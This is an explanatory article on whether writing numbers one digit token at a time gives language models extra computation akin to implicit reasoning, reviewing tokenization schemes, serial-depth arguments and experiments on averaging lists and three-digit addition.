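# Digit-by-digit number generation in language models: whether it acts as implicit reasoning, and what it costs

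## How a language model writes a number

In digit-by-digit number generation, a language model writes a number one digit at a time and runs its whole network again for each digit. It runs three times to write 578, whereas models that have a single symbol for the whole number run once. This difference is a side effect of how software splits text into pieces, but some researchers think it changes what a model can calculate. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that small models averaged lists of numbers better when they wrote the answer in several pieces. They attribute this to the extra runs, which could let a model refine its answer one digit at a time and learn step-by-step algorithms. If they are right, writing the answer digit by digit partly replaces writing out the reasoning. They also note that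 the extra runs require more computation and slow generation, even for calculations that don't need them.

Whether digit-by-digit generation acts as implicit reasoning depends on what the network can compute in one run and how much of that computation the next run can use.

### Tokens and forward passes

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary that often has around 100,000 entries. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes generation as a loop. A tokenizer converts the prompt into tokens. The network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one entry (often the highest-scoring), and the program appends it to the token history. The network then runs again on the longer history, until a stop signal or a length limit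 ends the loop.

A language model produces each new token in one run of the network, called a forward pass. Most language models are transformers, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds a marker for its position in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each position's vector using the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so each pass uses the same number for a hard sum as for an easy one.

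During training, the model also predicts each next token in a stretch of text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce these losses. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own guesses, a method called teacher forcing (*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, 2023). Training can process every position at once because the correct tokens are known in advance, while generation has to produce each token before it can start the pass for the next one.

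### One sum, three schemes

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the sum 347 + 231 = 578 to show how much the tokenizer affects the way a model reads and writes numbers. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 give each digit its own token, so they read the question as eight tokens and write the answer as three, in three passes. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 give every number of up to three digits its own token, so they read four tokens and write one. They split longer numbers into three-digit chunks, normally from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

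Single-token encodings give any number one token, whatever its length. Kreitner and colleagues compare three designs. xVal multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. FoNE encodes the number in sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. BitTokens, their own proposal, uses the 64-bit format in which computers normally store decimal numbers. In all three, the model emits a generic number token, and the value comes from the top-layer vector of the same forward pass.

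| Scheme | Question as read | Answer as written | Passes to write 578 | Passes to write 1234567 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5, 7, 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Three-digit chunks | 347, +, 231, = | 578 | 1 | 3 |
| Single-token numbers | 347, +, 231, = | 578 | 1 | 1 |

### What one pass leaves for the next

Each pass produces a new token and the activations that the layers computed, which software stores in a cache. According to JAX's *All About Transformer Inference*, a technical guide, the network processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. It then processes each new token in its own pass, reading the cache and adding to it. The cache is large; *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a single vector of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits.

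A model can store a partial calculation in one pass and continue it in the next, but only in layers above the one that computed the stored result. Attention in a given layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions.

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, counting each layer here as one step. The vectors at the bottom of the model come straight from the tokens, so their chains have length zero. A first-layer vector depends only on bottom vectors, so its chain has length one, however many positions it draws on. Each further layer adds one step. The top vector in a 32-layer model therefore has a chain of length 32 whether the cache holds ten positions or ten thousand, so stored activations do not increase the serial depth.

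*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) tested models on tracing programs of 100 statements that repeatedly changed the values of a few variables. In a standard transformer, a layer cannot read earlier results from the layers above it, so each change puts the current value one layer higher until the layers run out. With three variables, a standard four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and doubling the layers raised that only to 47.4%. A redesigned network, in which the lowest layer could read earlier results from the highest, reached 99.1%.

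A single pass through a 32-layer model allows at most 32 sequential steps, but the token it produces becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, which can add 32 more. If the model writes 578 one digit at a time, the three digits can therefore draw on 32, 64 and 96 sequential steps. A model that writes 578 as one token has at most 32 for the whole number. Since the first digit gets no more steps than that single token, any benefit from the extra depth is limited to the second and later digits.

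The number of layers is a crude measure of serial depth because each layer contains many operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, it gives one pass a serial depth of at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context. Doubling the context therefore raises the upper bound by 20 steps. Generating a token and running the model again adds another pass, with its own upper bound of more than 11,000 steps. A trained model may use far fewer steps than these bounds allow.

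The route through the token is deep but carries very little information. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) note in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that a token can carry at most log₂ of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for 100,000 entries. A single decimal digit can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is roughly 1/12,000 of the 40,960 bits in the vector above.

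A written digit often gives the next pass little useful information. In 347 + 231, the hundreds digits are 3 and 2, so the answer can begin only with 5 or 6, depending on whether the tens column carries. A written 5 therefore gives the next pass one fact, that the tens column does not carry. The token adds no information about the problem, which the model can read throughout, but it means the lower layers do not have to work out the carry again.

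Some evidence suggests that feeding back only the chosen token limits what a model can do. Tirosh and colleagues built models that also feed back their probabilities for a range of next tokens. They tested models on working out the combined effect of a series of reshufflings of five objects. Ordinary two-layer transformers did no better than chance on series of 12 or more reshufflings, even with eight times the training. Two-layer models that also fed back probabilities solved every length up to 12, although they had learned to use the probabilities from the outputs of a transformer that itself failed at 12.

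### Three things that more tokens could bring

Suppose, then, that a model does better when it writes more tokens for the same number. The machinery allows for three different reasons.

The first is more serial steps, by the route just described. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer's number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Li and colleagues proved that with *T* intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. Their construction lets the tokens hold whatever the computation needs, but the digits of an answer can hold only the answer. They also found that the transformers they analyzed gain no such power if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their proof doesn't show that training will find the weights this requires.

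More tokens also allow more parallel computation, because each token adds a position with its own vector at every layer, and later passes can use all of them. London and Kanade (2025) distinguish this from serial depth in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*: tokens that a model generates and reads back make the computation deeper, while filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, only make it wider. Digits in the question also make it wider. A model with digit tokens has eight positions to work with before it writes anything, while a model with three-digit chunks has four. An experiment that changes the tokens on both sides of the equals sign therefore cannot show whether the question or the answer made the difference.

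The remaining possibility is that digit tokens give an easier training signal, regardless of how much the model computes when it answers. Baeumel and colleagues point out that blind guessing does equally badly under both schemes. Three random digits, each right one time in ten, are all right one time in a thousand, the same as a random three-digit token. But in training, each digit token has its own loss, while a single token for 578 has one loss that doesn't identify which digit was wrong.

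A whole-number token can earn partial credit because the loss depends on probabilities, so Baeumel and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say it earns none. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten numbers from 570 to 579 has a loss of about 2.3, against 6.9 for one that spreads it evenly over all thousand. The digit losses would add up to the same two totals. The actual disadvantage of whole-number tokens is that 578 and 571 are separate vocabulary entries with nothing linking them. Each is the correct answer in only about one example in a thousand, whereas a given digit comes up in about one position in ten.

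Learning theory gives the idea some support. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compared a learner that sees every token in a chain of steps with one that sees only the last. The number of training examples required need not grow with the length of the chain if the learner sees every token, but it can grow at almost any rate up to direct proportion if the learner sees only the last. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a puzzle in which predicting one token requires a series of hidden subroutines. An error in any of them makes the answer wrong, so the loss is all or nothing, and learning can take exponentially long. Both results concern hidden steps on the way to an answer, whereas the digits of 578 are parts of the answer itself. The theory therefore applies to them only to the extent that writing them in order follows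 the steps of the addition.

An easier training signal does not require more tokens, either. BitTokens applies a separate loss to each bit of the number in a single pass, so an all-or-nothing loss is a less plausible explanation for the averaging result, at least for that design.

Digit tokens could score higher because of more serial steps, more parallel work or the training signal. Only the first two add computation when the model answers. If the training signal explained the whole benefit, digit-by-digit output would be a good way to teach arithmetic but not a form of reasoning. A higher score is consistent with any of the three explanations, so each experiment on digit-by-digit output has to be tested against them all.

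### Answer digits and reasoning tokens

Many models write explicit reasoning tokens before they answer. The network produces these one per pass, as it does answer tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens are best understood as the state of a computation. Only the token sequence persists from one pass to the next, because the cache holds nothing that the network could not recompute from the tokens. They compare the network to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word to the board each time. Such a person would write down partial results, perhaps in a private shorthand.

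In the analogy, digit-by-digit output means that the person may write only the digits of the final answer, in order, and each has to be correct. Levy and colleagues distinguish answer tokens, which training shapes to state the solution and which therefore cannot openly record a computation, from reasoning tokens, which can take any form that helps. When a model adds 347 and 231, its second answer token has to be 7, so it cannot use that token to note a carry.

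In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the same restriction in models that write proteins. These models have a vocabulary of 20 amino acids, and no sequence of amino acids can express that the last one was a mistake. The researchers added a single token with that meaning and trained models to use it, and accuracy rose substantially. The ten digits are an even smaller vocabulary, and every string of them already stands for a number, so none is left to signal a mistake.

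The information a token holds may matter more than the number of tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares reasoning tokens to variables in a program, because they store intermediate values. In its multiplication experiments, the model kept most of its accuracy when each digit-wise step was stored as a value in one special token instead of written out in several tokens. This worked less well on another task, where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

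The answer also fixes the number of digits a model writes, whereas the number of reasoning tokens can grow with the problem. Adding two three-digit numbers takes one addition, and the answer has three or four digits. Adding a thousand of them takes 999 additions, but the answer has at most six digits, so the work grows almost a thousandfold while the number of passes at most doubles.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it cannot write out its reasoning. The study compared ordinary reasoning with a no-reasoning setting, in which the model had to answer at once, within 32 tokens for school-level word problems. Kurtulush acknowledges that generating a multi-token answer already takes several forward passes, but a short answer leaves no room for intermediate steps. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 23.1% of the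 problems in the no-reasoning setting and 91.1% when it could write out its steps, so any help from the passes behind a short answer fell far short of replacing them.

A model that answers directly can use the digits it has written to work out the next one, but it cannot revise them, so "refine" overstates what happens in digit-by-digit output. With reasoning tokens, a model can write 568, check it, and replace it with 578.

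## Averaging a list: the experiment behind the claim

The claim that digit-by-digit output works like reasoning comes from one result in a study of number encodings. Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic using five encodings: digit tokens, three-digit chunks, xVal, FoNE and their own BitTokens. BitTokens matched or beat the others on most tasks but fell far behind on averaging. Models that wrote the mean of a short list in several tokens got nearly every digit right, while the BitTokens model got about eight out of 15.

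### The models and the tasks

Every model in the comparison was a six-layer transformer with 117 million parameters, trained from random weights. The researchers gave the models nine kinds of problem. Three required only comparing numbers: finding the largest or smallest in a list, placing a number in an interval, and sorting. The other six were addition (including subtraction), multiplication, division, exponentiation, the mean and the standard deviation. The numbers ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits, so memorizing answers wouldn't help a model much.

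The result on averages comes from models that were each trained on a single task. Kreitner and colleagues generated 30 million training problems and 10,000 test problems per task, and trained each model on up to 10 billion tokens. On the harder tasks, including the mean, training began with easy problems and moved to harder ones as the model's score improved. In the tests, the models answered without using any reasoning tokens.

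A typical mean problem is "What is the mean of the list" followed by two to five numbers in brackets. To write an answer with 15 significant digits, a model needs 15 forward passes if each token is one digit and at least five if tokens hold up to three digits, not counting the decimal point.

### Three ways to put a number in one token

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest of the single-token encodings. It multiplies a learned vector by the number's value, so the vector's direction marks it as a number and its length represents the value. To write a number, a separate output step called a number head converts the top-layer vector into a single value. Training reduces the squared difference between that value and the correct one.

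xVal makes the output vary smoothly with the input, which suits measurements such as temperatures. It is a poor fit for exact arithmetic. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, which interferes with a value stored as length, so xVal has to squeeze every number into the range from −5 to 5. Kreitner and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to do this, but that range leaves too little room to tell 15-digit numbers apart.

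FoNE, which Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FoNE*, works like a set of clocks. Each digit place has its own hand, which goes round once every 10 for the units, once every 100 for the tens and once every 1,000 for the hundreds. For 578, the hands stand at 0.8, 0.78 and 0.578 of a full turn. The encoding stores each hand's position as two numbers:

φ(*x*, *T*) = (cos(2π*x*/*T*), sin(2π*x*/*T*)), with *T* = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

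The slowest clock alone could in principle identify the number, but 578 and 579 are only about a third of a degree apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the fastest clock. To write a number, the model takes two values per digit from its top-layer vector and picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose fixed position fits them best. Each digit of the number has its own training loss.

Adding two numbers in this encoding only requires adding the turns. The hands for 347 stand at 0.7, 0.47 and 0.347 of a turn, and those for 231 at 0.1, 0.31 and 0.231. The sums are 0.8, 0.78 and 0.578, which are the positions for 578. Carries need no separate step. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues argue in a formal analysis that a network would have to convert the positions back into digits, multiply those, carry, and encode the result again.

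The 64-bit format behind BitTokens has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent *E* and 52 for the fraction *f*:

value = ±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 1023)

The number 578 equals 1.12890625 × 2⁹, so its exponent field holds 1,032 and its fraction bits are 001000010 followed by 43 zeros. Each bit has its own place in the vector. The model also receives the bits of the reciprocal, 1/578, which Kreitner and colleagues added to make division easier. When the model writes a number, the number head estimates a probability for each bit and rounds it to 0 or 1.

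### How the models scored

Exact matches are a harsh standard for 15-digit answers, so Kreitner and colleagues devised a score called log-sMAPE that gives partial credit. It starts from the relative error between the model's answer *ŷ* and the correct answer *y*:

error = |*ŷ* − *y*| / (|*ŷ*| + |*y*|)

score = min(1, −log₁₀(error) / 15)

In practice, a tiny constant keeps the logarithm defined when the error is zero. If the correct answer is 366 and the model writes 367, the error is 1/733, its base-10 logarithm is about −2.87, and the score is 0.19. Roughly, the score is the share of the 15 digits that the model gets right before its first mistake, so three correct digits score about 0.2. An answer with the wrong sign scores zero.

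The published figures are averages over many test problems, so a score of 0.5 could mean seven or eight correct digits on every problem, or perfect answers to half the problems and useless answers to the rest.

| Task | Digit tokens | Three-digit chunks | BitTokens | FoNE | xVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.090 |
| Multiplication | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.985 | 0.328 | 0.096 |
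| Division | 0.773 | 0.564 | 0.995 | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| Mean of 2 to 5 numbers | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.534 | 0.444 | 0.060 |
| Exponentiation | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.391 | 0.366 | 0.047 |
| Standard deviation | 0.420 | 0.365 | 0.354 | 0.191 | 0.057 |

When averaging a list, both schemes that write several tokens scored close to perfect, and no single-token scheme scored much above half. The result reversed for multiplication and division, where the single-token BitTokens model handled long numbers almost without error in one pass through six layers. Digit tokens did much worse than BitTokens on division.

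xVal's 0.060 on the mean has little bearing on the claim, because xVal couldn't add two numbers either. FoNE's low scores partly reflect the range of numbers in the test. Zhou and colleagues had used it on much shorter numbers, such as six-digit sums and products of four-digit numbers, and reported perfect accuracy on addition, subtraction and multiplication. On six-digit decimal addition, their model reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, a sixty-fourth of what digit tokens or chunks required. Writing a number in one pass is therefore no handicap for short sums.

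No scheme did well on exponentiation or the standard deviation. Digit tokens scored highest on both, but below 50% and only slightly ahead of the other schemes. Both tasks take several operations in a row, so extra passes should have helped more if they were a general substitute for reasoning. A standard deviation requires the mean, then the squared distances from it, then their average and a square root. The digits of the final answer are of little use for storing those intermediate results, which may be why the extra passes helped so little.

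Kreitner and colleagues also trained models on all nine tasks and ordinary text together, varying the cap on any one task's share of training. Digit tokens scored between 0.779 and 0.819 on the mean, and BitTokens between 0.381 and 0.489, so the gap doesn't depend on training a model for averages alone. The digit model led on exponentiation when models were trained on a single task, but in the joint runs BitTokens was ahead at every setting, with 0.312 to 0.374 against 0.253 to 0.313.

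### The explanation

The October 2025 version of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues) states the claim in its strongest form, that generating an answer over several passes "effectively enables a form of 'reasoning'". The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 omits that phrase but keeps the argument that several passes let a model learn iterative algorithms, which repeat a simple step until the answer is complete.

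The 2026 version adds an appendix on why BitTokens fails at averages. Kreitner and colleagues reason that a model with *L* layers that writes *T* digits effectively has *L* × *T* layers. A six-layer model writing 15 digits would therefore have 90 effective layers, compared with six for BitTokens, though all 90 are available only for the last digit.

They also suggest that the digits already written act as an external scratchpad, which can store partial sums or carries. The model could begin with a rough estimate and then work on the residual, meaning whatever is left after subtracting the digits so far:

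*S* − (*d*₁ · 10⁻¹ + *d*₂ · 10⁻² + …)

Here *S* is the total and *d*₁, *d*₂, … are the written digits. For an average, either *S* must be the mean, suitably scaled, or the digits must be multiplied by the length of the list before the subtraction.

Answer digits can hold only the answer, so this scratchpad can only work indirectly. Long division shows how it could.

### Long division without writing the remainders

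The numbers 417, 385 and 296 sum to 1098, and dividing by 3 gives their average, 366. Long division works through the sum from left to right, and each step produces one digit of the answer and a remainder to carry into the next step.

| Pass | Sum so far | Number to divide by 3 | Digit written | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 − 3 × 3 = 1 |
| 2 | 109 | 19 | 6 | 109 − 3 × 36 = 1 |
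| 3 | 1098 | 18 | 6 | 1098 − 3 × 366 = 0 |

A person would write the remainders down, but the model writes only 3, 6 and 6. It can recover each remainder from the sum and the digits it has already written, as the last column shows. For example, after writing 36, it can subtract 3 × 36 = 108 from 109 and carry the 1 into the last step.

Finding the remainder takes very little arithmetic. It is always smaller than ten, so the final digits of the two numbers are enough to find it. For 109 and 108, 9 minus 8 gives 1. However long the numbers are, the model needs only one digit of the sum and the last digit it wrote. Each pass could then repeat the same small step, as an iterative algorithm requires.

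But the sum appears nowhere in the text, so the network has to work out 1098 internally, or at least the part of it that the current step uses. It can't avoid this by averaging the columns from the left, because lower columns can change higher digits. In the list 299, 199, 199, the hundreds digits add up to 4, and dividing 4 by 3 gives a first digit of 1, but the mean is 232.33. To write the first 2, the model has to take the tens into account in the first pass, when it has no extra depth and no written digits to build on.

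The written digits may not save much work on the remainders, either. When a list has two or five numbers, the remainder depends only on the latest digit of the sum. With four numbers, it depends on the last two digits. With three, it depends on every digit so far, but the model can add those digits up and use the total instead. For example, 109 and 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. A model that has found the sum could therefore get every remainder in this experiment without looking at the answer digits it has already written.

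So extra passes might help by splitting up the work, without any refinement. A digit-token model can use a whole pass for one digit, while a BitTokens model has to predict the sign, the exponent and 52 fraction bits at once from one vector. The benefit would then come from more total computation rather than a longer chain of steps.

Accuracy at each digit position would help tell these explanations apart, but the published scores don't include it. If BitTokens lacks serial depth, its answers should start correctly and go wrong later, since six layers are evidently enough for a digit-token model to find the first digit. Errors from the start would suggest that the single pass has too much to compute at once, or that something else about the encoding causes the errors.

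### What else differed between the models

The explanation came after the result, and Kreitner and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only the number of passes. Switching from digit tokens to BitTokens also changes how the model reads the question, which number base it works in and how training measures its errors. For a list of two to five numbers, the digit-token model reads about 60 tokens and the BitTokens model about 11, so the digit-token model has over five times as many positions for parallel work before it writes anything. The training problems also differed slightly. Kreitner and colleagues explained in the first version that they made a second training set for BitTokens, which varied the precision of the numbers in bits instead of decimal digits, although every model took the same test.

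The digit-token model did better even though it trained on fewer problems. All models had the same token budget, and a problem written in digit tokens takes up several times as many.

The chunk model's result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It scored slightly higher than the digit-token model on the mean (0.976 against 0.965) with fewer passes, so there is no sign here that splitting the answer more finely improves it. For addition, multiplication and division, answers in chunks took a little over half as many passes as answers in digit tokens. If the same held for averages, the last chunk could draw on only a little over half as many layers as the last digit. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the smaller number of passes may be enough, and having several passes instead of one could still help a lot.

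The scores don't follow the number of passes on other tasks either. In multiplication, the best model wrote its answer in one pass, the runner-up used about 17 and the third used about nine. A suitable encoding helped more there than any advantage digit tokens have over chunks, and it needed no extra passes.

### The missing reciprocal

A rival explanation starts from how BitTokens models divide. Each number comes with its reciprocal, so a model can compute *a* ÷ *b* as *a* × (1/*b*), and BitTokens models are good at multiplication. When Kreitner and colleagues left out the reciprocals, the division score fell from 0.995 to 0.351.

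Averaging also ends with a division, but the question never states the length of the list as a number. A model that reads 417, 385 and 296 receives the reciprocals of those three numbers, which don't help here, but not 1/3. It has to count the numbers and produce 1/3 itself. BitTokens may therefore score badly on averages because the input lacks the reciprocal it relies on for division, rather than because it has only one pass. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, and the researchers neither proposed nor tested it.

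FoNE's results fit this account reasonably well. Adding up a list is easy in its encoding, at least in principle, and dividing is hard. FoNE scored 0.851 on addition, 0.236 on division and 0.444 on the mean.

The missing reciprocal is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Ordinary division involves a new divisor each time, but the mean task has only four, and a model could memorize their reciprocals. Dividing by 2 or 4 is trivial in binary because it just lowers the exponent by one or two. Only 3 and 5 have reciprocals that repeat endlessly in binary.

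A rough calculation supports this doubt. BitTokens scored 0.351 on division without reciprocals. If it scored the same on lists of three and five numbers and averaged lists of two and four perfectly, its overall score would be about 0.68, assuming the four lengths are equally common. The actual score was 0.534, so the model probably also has trouble adding the numbers.

The failure analysis in the 2026 appendix also suggests that the adding causes the errors. Kreitner and colleagues found that BitTokens did well when the numbers in a list shared many leading digits. To average their example of 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, the model can keep 5231 and average only the decimals. For 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9, it has to line up numbers of very different sizes and use all their digits. Scores dropped sharply once the spread of a list exceeded the size of its mean.

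In the 64-bit format, lining numbers up means shifting their fraction bits by the difference between their exponents. BitTokens models do this almost perfectly for two numbers, as the addition score of 0.998 shows. Adding five numbers could take several such operations in a row before the division begins, and six layers may not be enough. This part of the evidence favors the researchers' view that BitTokens runs out of serial depth.

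GPT-5 with minimal reasoning writes long numbers in several tokens, but it had similar trouble with the harder lists. The extra passes this requires are evidently not enough by themselves, at least for a general model that hasn't specialized in averages.

### Limits of the network or limits of training

During training, the BitTokens model mastered harder and harder lists up to difficulty level 13, then stopped improving. The difficulty scale, which reaches about 30, measures how widely a list's numbers are spread relative to the size of their mean. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of what it can reliably compute in one pass.

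Their other experiments show how risky that conclusion is. In joint training on the simpler tasks, BitTokens scored 0.991 on multiplication when the problems became gradually harder, and only 0.385 when they didn't. In both cases, the network had six layers and used one pass for the number. Someone who saw only the lower score might have wrongly concluded that a single pass can't multiply long numbers.

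The number base made a similar difference. When Kreitner and colleagues replaced the binary encoding with a base-10 version, the multiplication score in joint training fell to 0.526, again with no change in depth. Digit tokens, which also use base 10, scored 0.893 under the same kind of training. This comparison is more favorable to the claim, since the model with more passes scores higher when both use base 10, though the two models also receive the question in different forms.

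A low score therefore shows that the network didn't learn a good method in training, though one might still fit in six layers. Digit tokens might have made the method for averages easier to learn, even if the BitTokens network could have carried it out in one pass.

### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test of serial depth would be to give the BitTokens model more layers. If six layers are too few for a long chain of additions and a division, the score on averages should rise with 12 or 24. More layers also add parameters, so each deeper model would need to be compared with a six-layer model that has wider layers and the same number of parameters. If the wider model improved just as much, depth would not explain the improvement.

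Looped layers would avoid that complication. The network would run its six layers several times before the number head produced the answer, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. Since the model writes no digits between loops, a large improvement would show that it needed the extra steps but not the written digits. If looping failed where digit tokens succeed, the more likely explanation would be the digits themselves or the training they provide.

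Filler tokens between the question and the answer would test whether extra parallel computation helps, since they make the computation wider but not deeper. If they closed most of the gap, the digit-token model's advantage would seem to come from parallel work rather than step-by-step refinement.

The rival explanation would be easier to check. Researchers could ask for "the mean of these 3 numbers", so that the model receives 3 and its reciprocal along with the list. They could also sort the existing test results by list length. If BitTokens does much better on lists of two and four than on lists of three and five, division is a large part of its problem.

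A further experiment would let the BitTokens model write the sum as one number token and then the mean as another. Kreitner and colleagues leave intermediate steps of this kind to future work. This would add only one pass, but that pass could read the exact sum, which is never available to a digit-token model. If the BitTokens model then matched the digit-token model, one explicit reasoning step would have replaced about 14 extra passes.

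None of these experiments changes the answer format alone. A test that did would have a model read the list in BitTokens and write the mean in digit tokens, with the same network and training problems. A score near 0.965 would mean the advantage comes from how the model writes its answer, though the reason could still be an easier training signal rather than the extra passes. If the score stayed near 0.534, the advantage would have to come from how the digit-token model reads the list, and the extra passes would contribute little.

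## Three-digit addition with input and output tokens varied separately

The averaging experiment changed the tokens of the question and answer together, so it can't show which mattered. Baeumel and colleagues varied them separately in an easier task, adding two numbers whose sum is at most 999. They conclude that the answer's tokens are what matters, because they determine what a model has to solve in one forward pass and what the training loss rewards. Their training curves support this better than their accuracy scores do. The best models that read digits and wrote the sum as a single token got about 99% of sums right, so one pass can be enough for three-digit addition.

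### Four kinds of model

Widely used language models read and write numbers with the same tokenizer. To vary input and output tokens separately, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models in all four combinations: digit-to-digit, digit-to-whole, whole-to-digit and whole-to-whole. A digit-to-whole model, for example, reads the question in digit tokens but writes the sum as one token.

All four models shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the numbers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. A model with digit tokens wrote numbers using only the entries from 0 to 9, so the researchers could mix the schemes without altering the network. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss.

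To make a training problem, the researchers drew a sum at random from 0 to 999 and split it at random into two numbers. They set aside 500 problems for testing. Each model trained for 200,000 steps of 256 problems each, about 51 million examples in total. Only about 500,000 different problems exist, so each one appeared about 100 times on average during a model's training. For each combination of tokens, the researchers tried 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) with 10 random seeds each, for a total of 720 models across all token combinations.

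In the main experiment, the models read and wrote numbers with the least significant digit first, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries then move in the same direction as the writing, so no digit of the sum depends on a later one.

### What the loss rewards

According to the training-signal explanation, digit answers are easier to learn because the model chooses each digit from ten options and gets a separate loss for it, whereas it chooses a whole sum from 1,000 options and gets a single loss. The rarity of each whole number in training is probably the larger handicap. In this experiment, 578 was the correct token in about 51,000 training examples, while 8 was the correct units digit in about 5.1 million.

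Baeumel and colleagues also propose a minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model calculates what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to calculate more. If so, a model about to write the whole sum as one token should have calculated all three digits, while a model about to write a single digit should not yet have calculated the others.

### The training curves

The training curves fit this explanation well. At the learning rate (0.0001) and weight decay (0.01) the researchers highlight, digit-to-digit models quickly reached top accuracy with every seed. Whole-to-whole models scored lower, and some seeds never converged. The mixed models behaved like the models with the same kind of output tokens, so whole-to-digit models trained about as well as digit-to-digit models, and digit-to-whole models had the same trouble as whole-to-whole models.

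A larger network doesn't remove the problem. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on the same kind of sum, with each number written as a single token in both the input and the output. They ran AdamW, a common training method, with two random seeds. One model fitted the training problems and later, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones, while the other never did better than chance on new problems.

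### The best runs

The pattern is different for accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues report the average of the five best checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for each combination of input and output tokens. The last column below averages the four best checkpoints from a repeat of the experiment in most-significant-first order.

| Question | Answer | Passes for the answer | Sum correct | Hundreds correct | Tens correct | Units correct | Sum correct, most-significant-first |
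|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 1 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 3 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 1 | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 | 0.899 |

In least-significant-first order, digit-to-whole models got five or six of the 500 test problems wrong on average, whole-to-digit models got seven wrong, and whole-to-whole models got about 74 wrong. Changing the answer from digits to a whole number lowered accuracy by 0.011 when the question was in digits and by 0.133 when it was in whole numbers. Changing the question from digits to whole numbers had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy by 0.014 with a digit answer and by 0.136 with a whole-number answer. In these runs, the input format mattered about as much as the output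 format, and only the whole-to-whole models did badly.

The scores for most-significant-first order support the researchers' claim more strongly. Both kinds of model that answer digit by digit solved every test problem, while digit-to-whole models averaged 0.957. But the best digit-to-whole model also got all 500 problems right, in one pass through four layers.

Differences of a few points between these averages mean little. Digit order can't affect a whole-to-whole model, because each number is a single token and reversing its digits would only rename the vocabulary entry. But the model's average rose from 0.853 to 0.899 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Part of the rise comes from averaging four checkpoints instead of five, but the top four from the first experiment average only 0.869. The other three points or so must come from different seeds and settings. The gap between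 0.989 and 0.986 is therefore negligible, and the gap between 0.957 and 1.000 is not much larger than chance could produce.

The training curves use a learning rate of 0.0001, but all ten of the best mixed models in least-significant-first order trained at 0.001. So the evidence that digit-to-whole models train as badly as whole-to-whole ones comes from a setting that produced none of the best digit-to-whole models. Counting successful runs across all 18 settings would be a fairer comparison.

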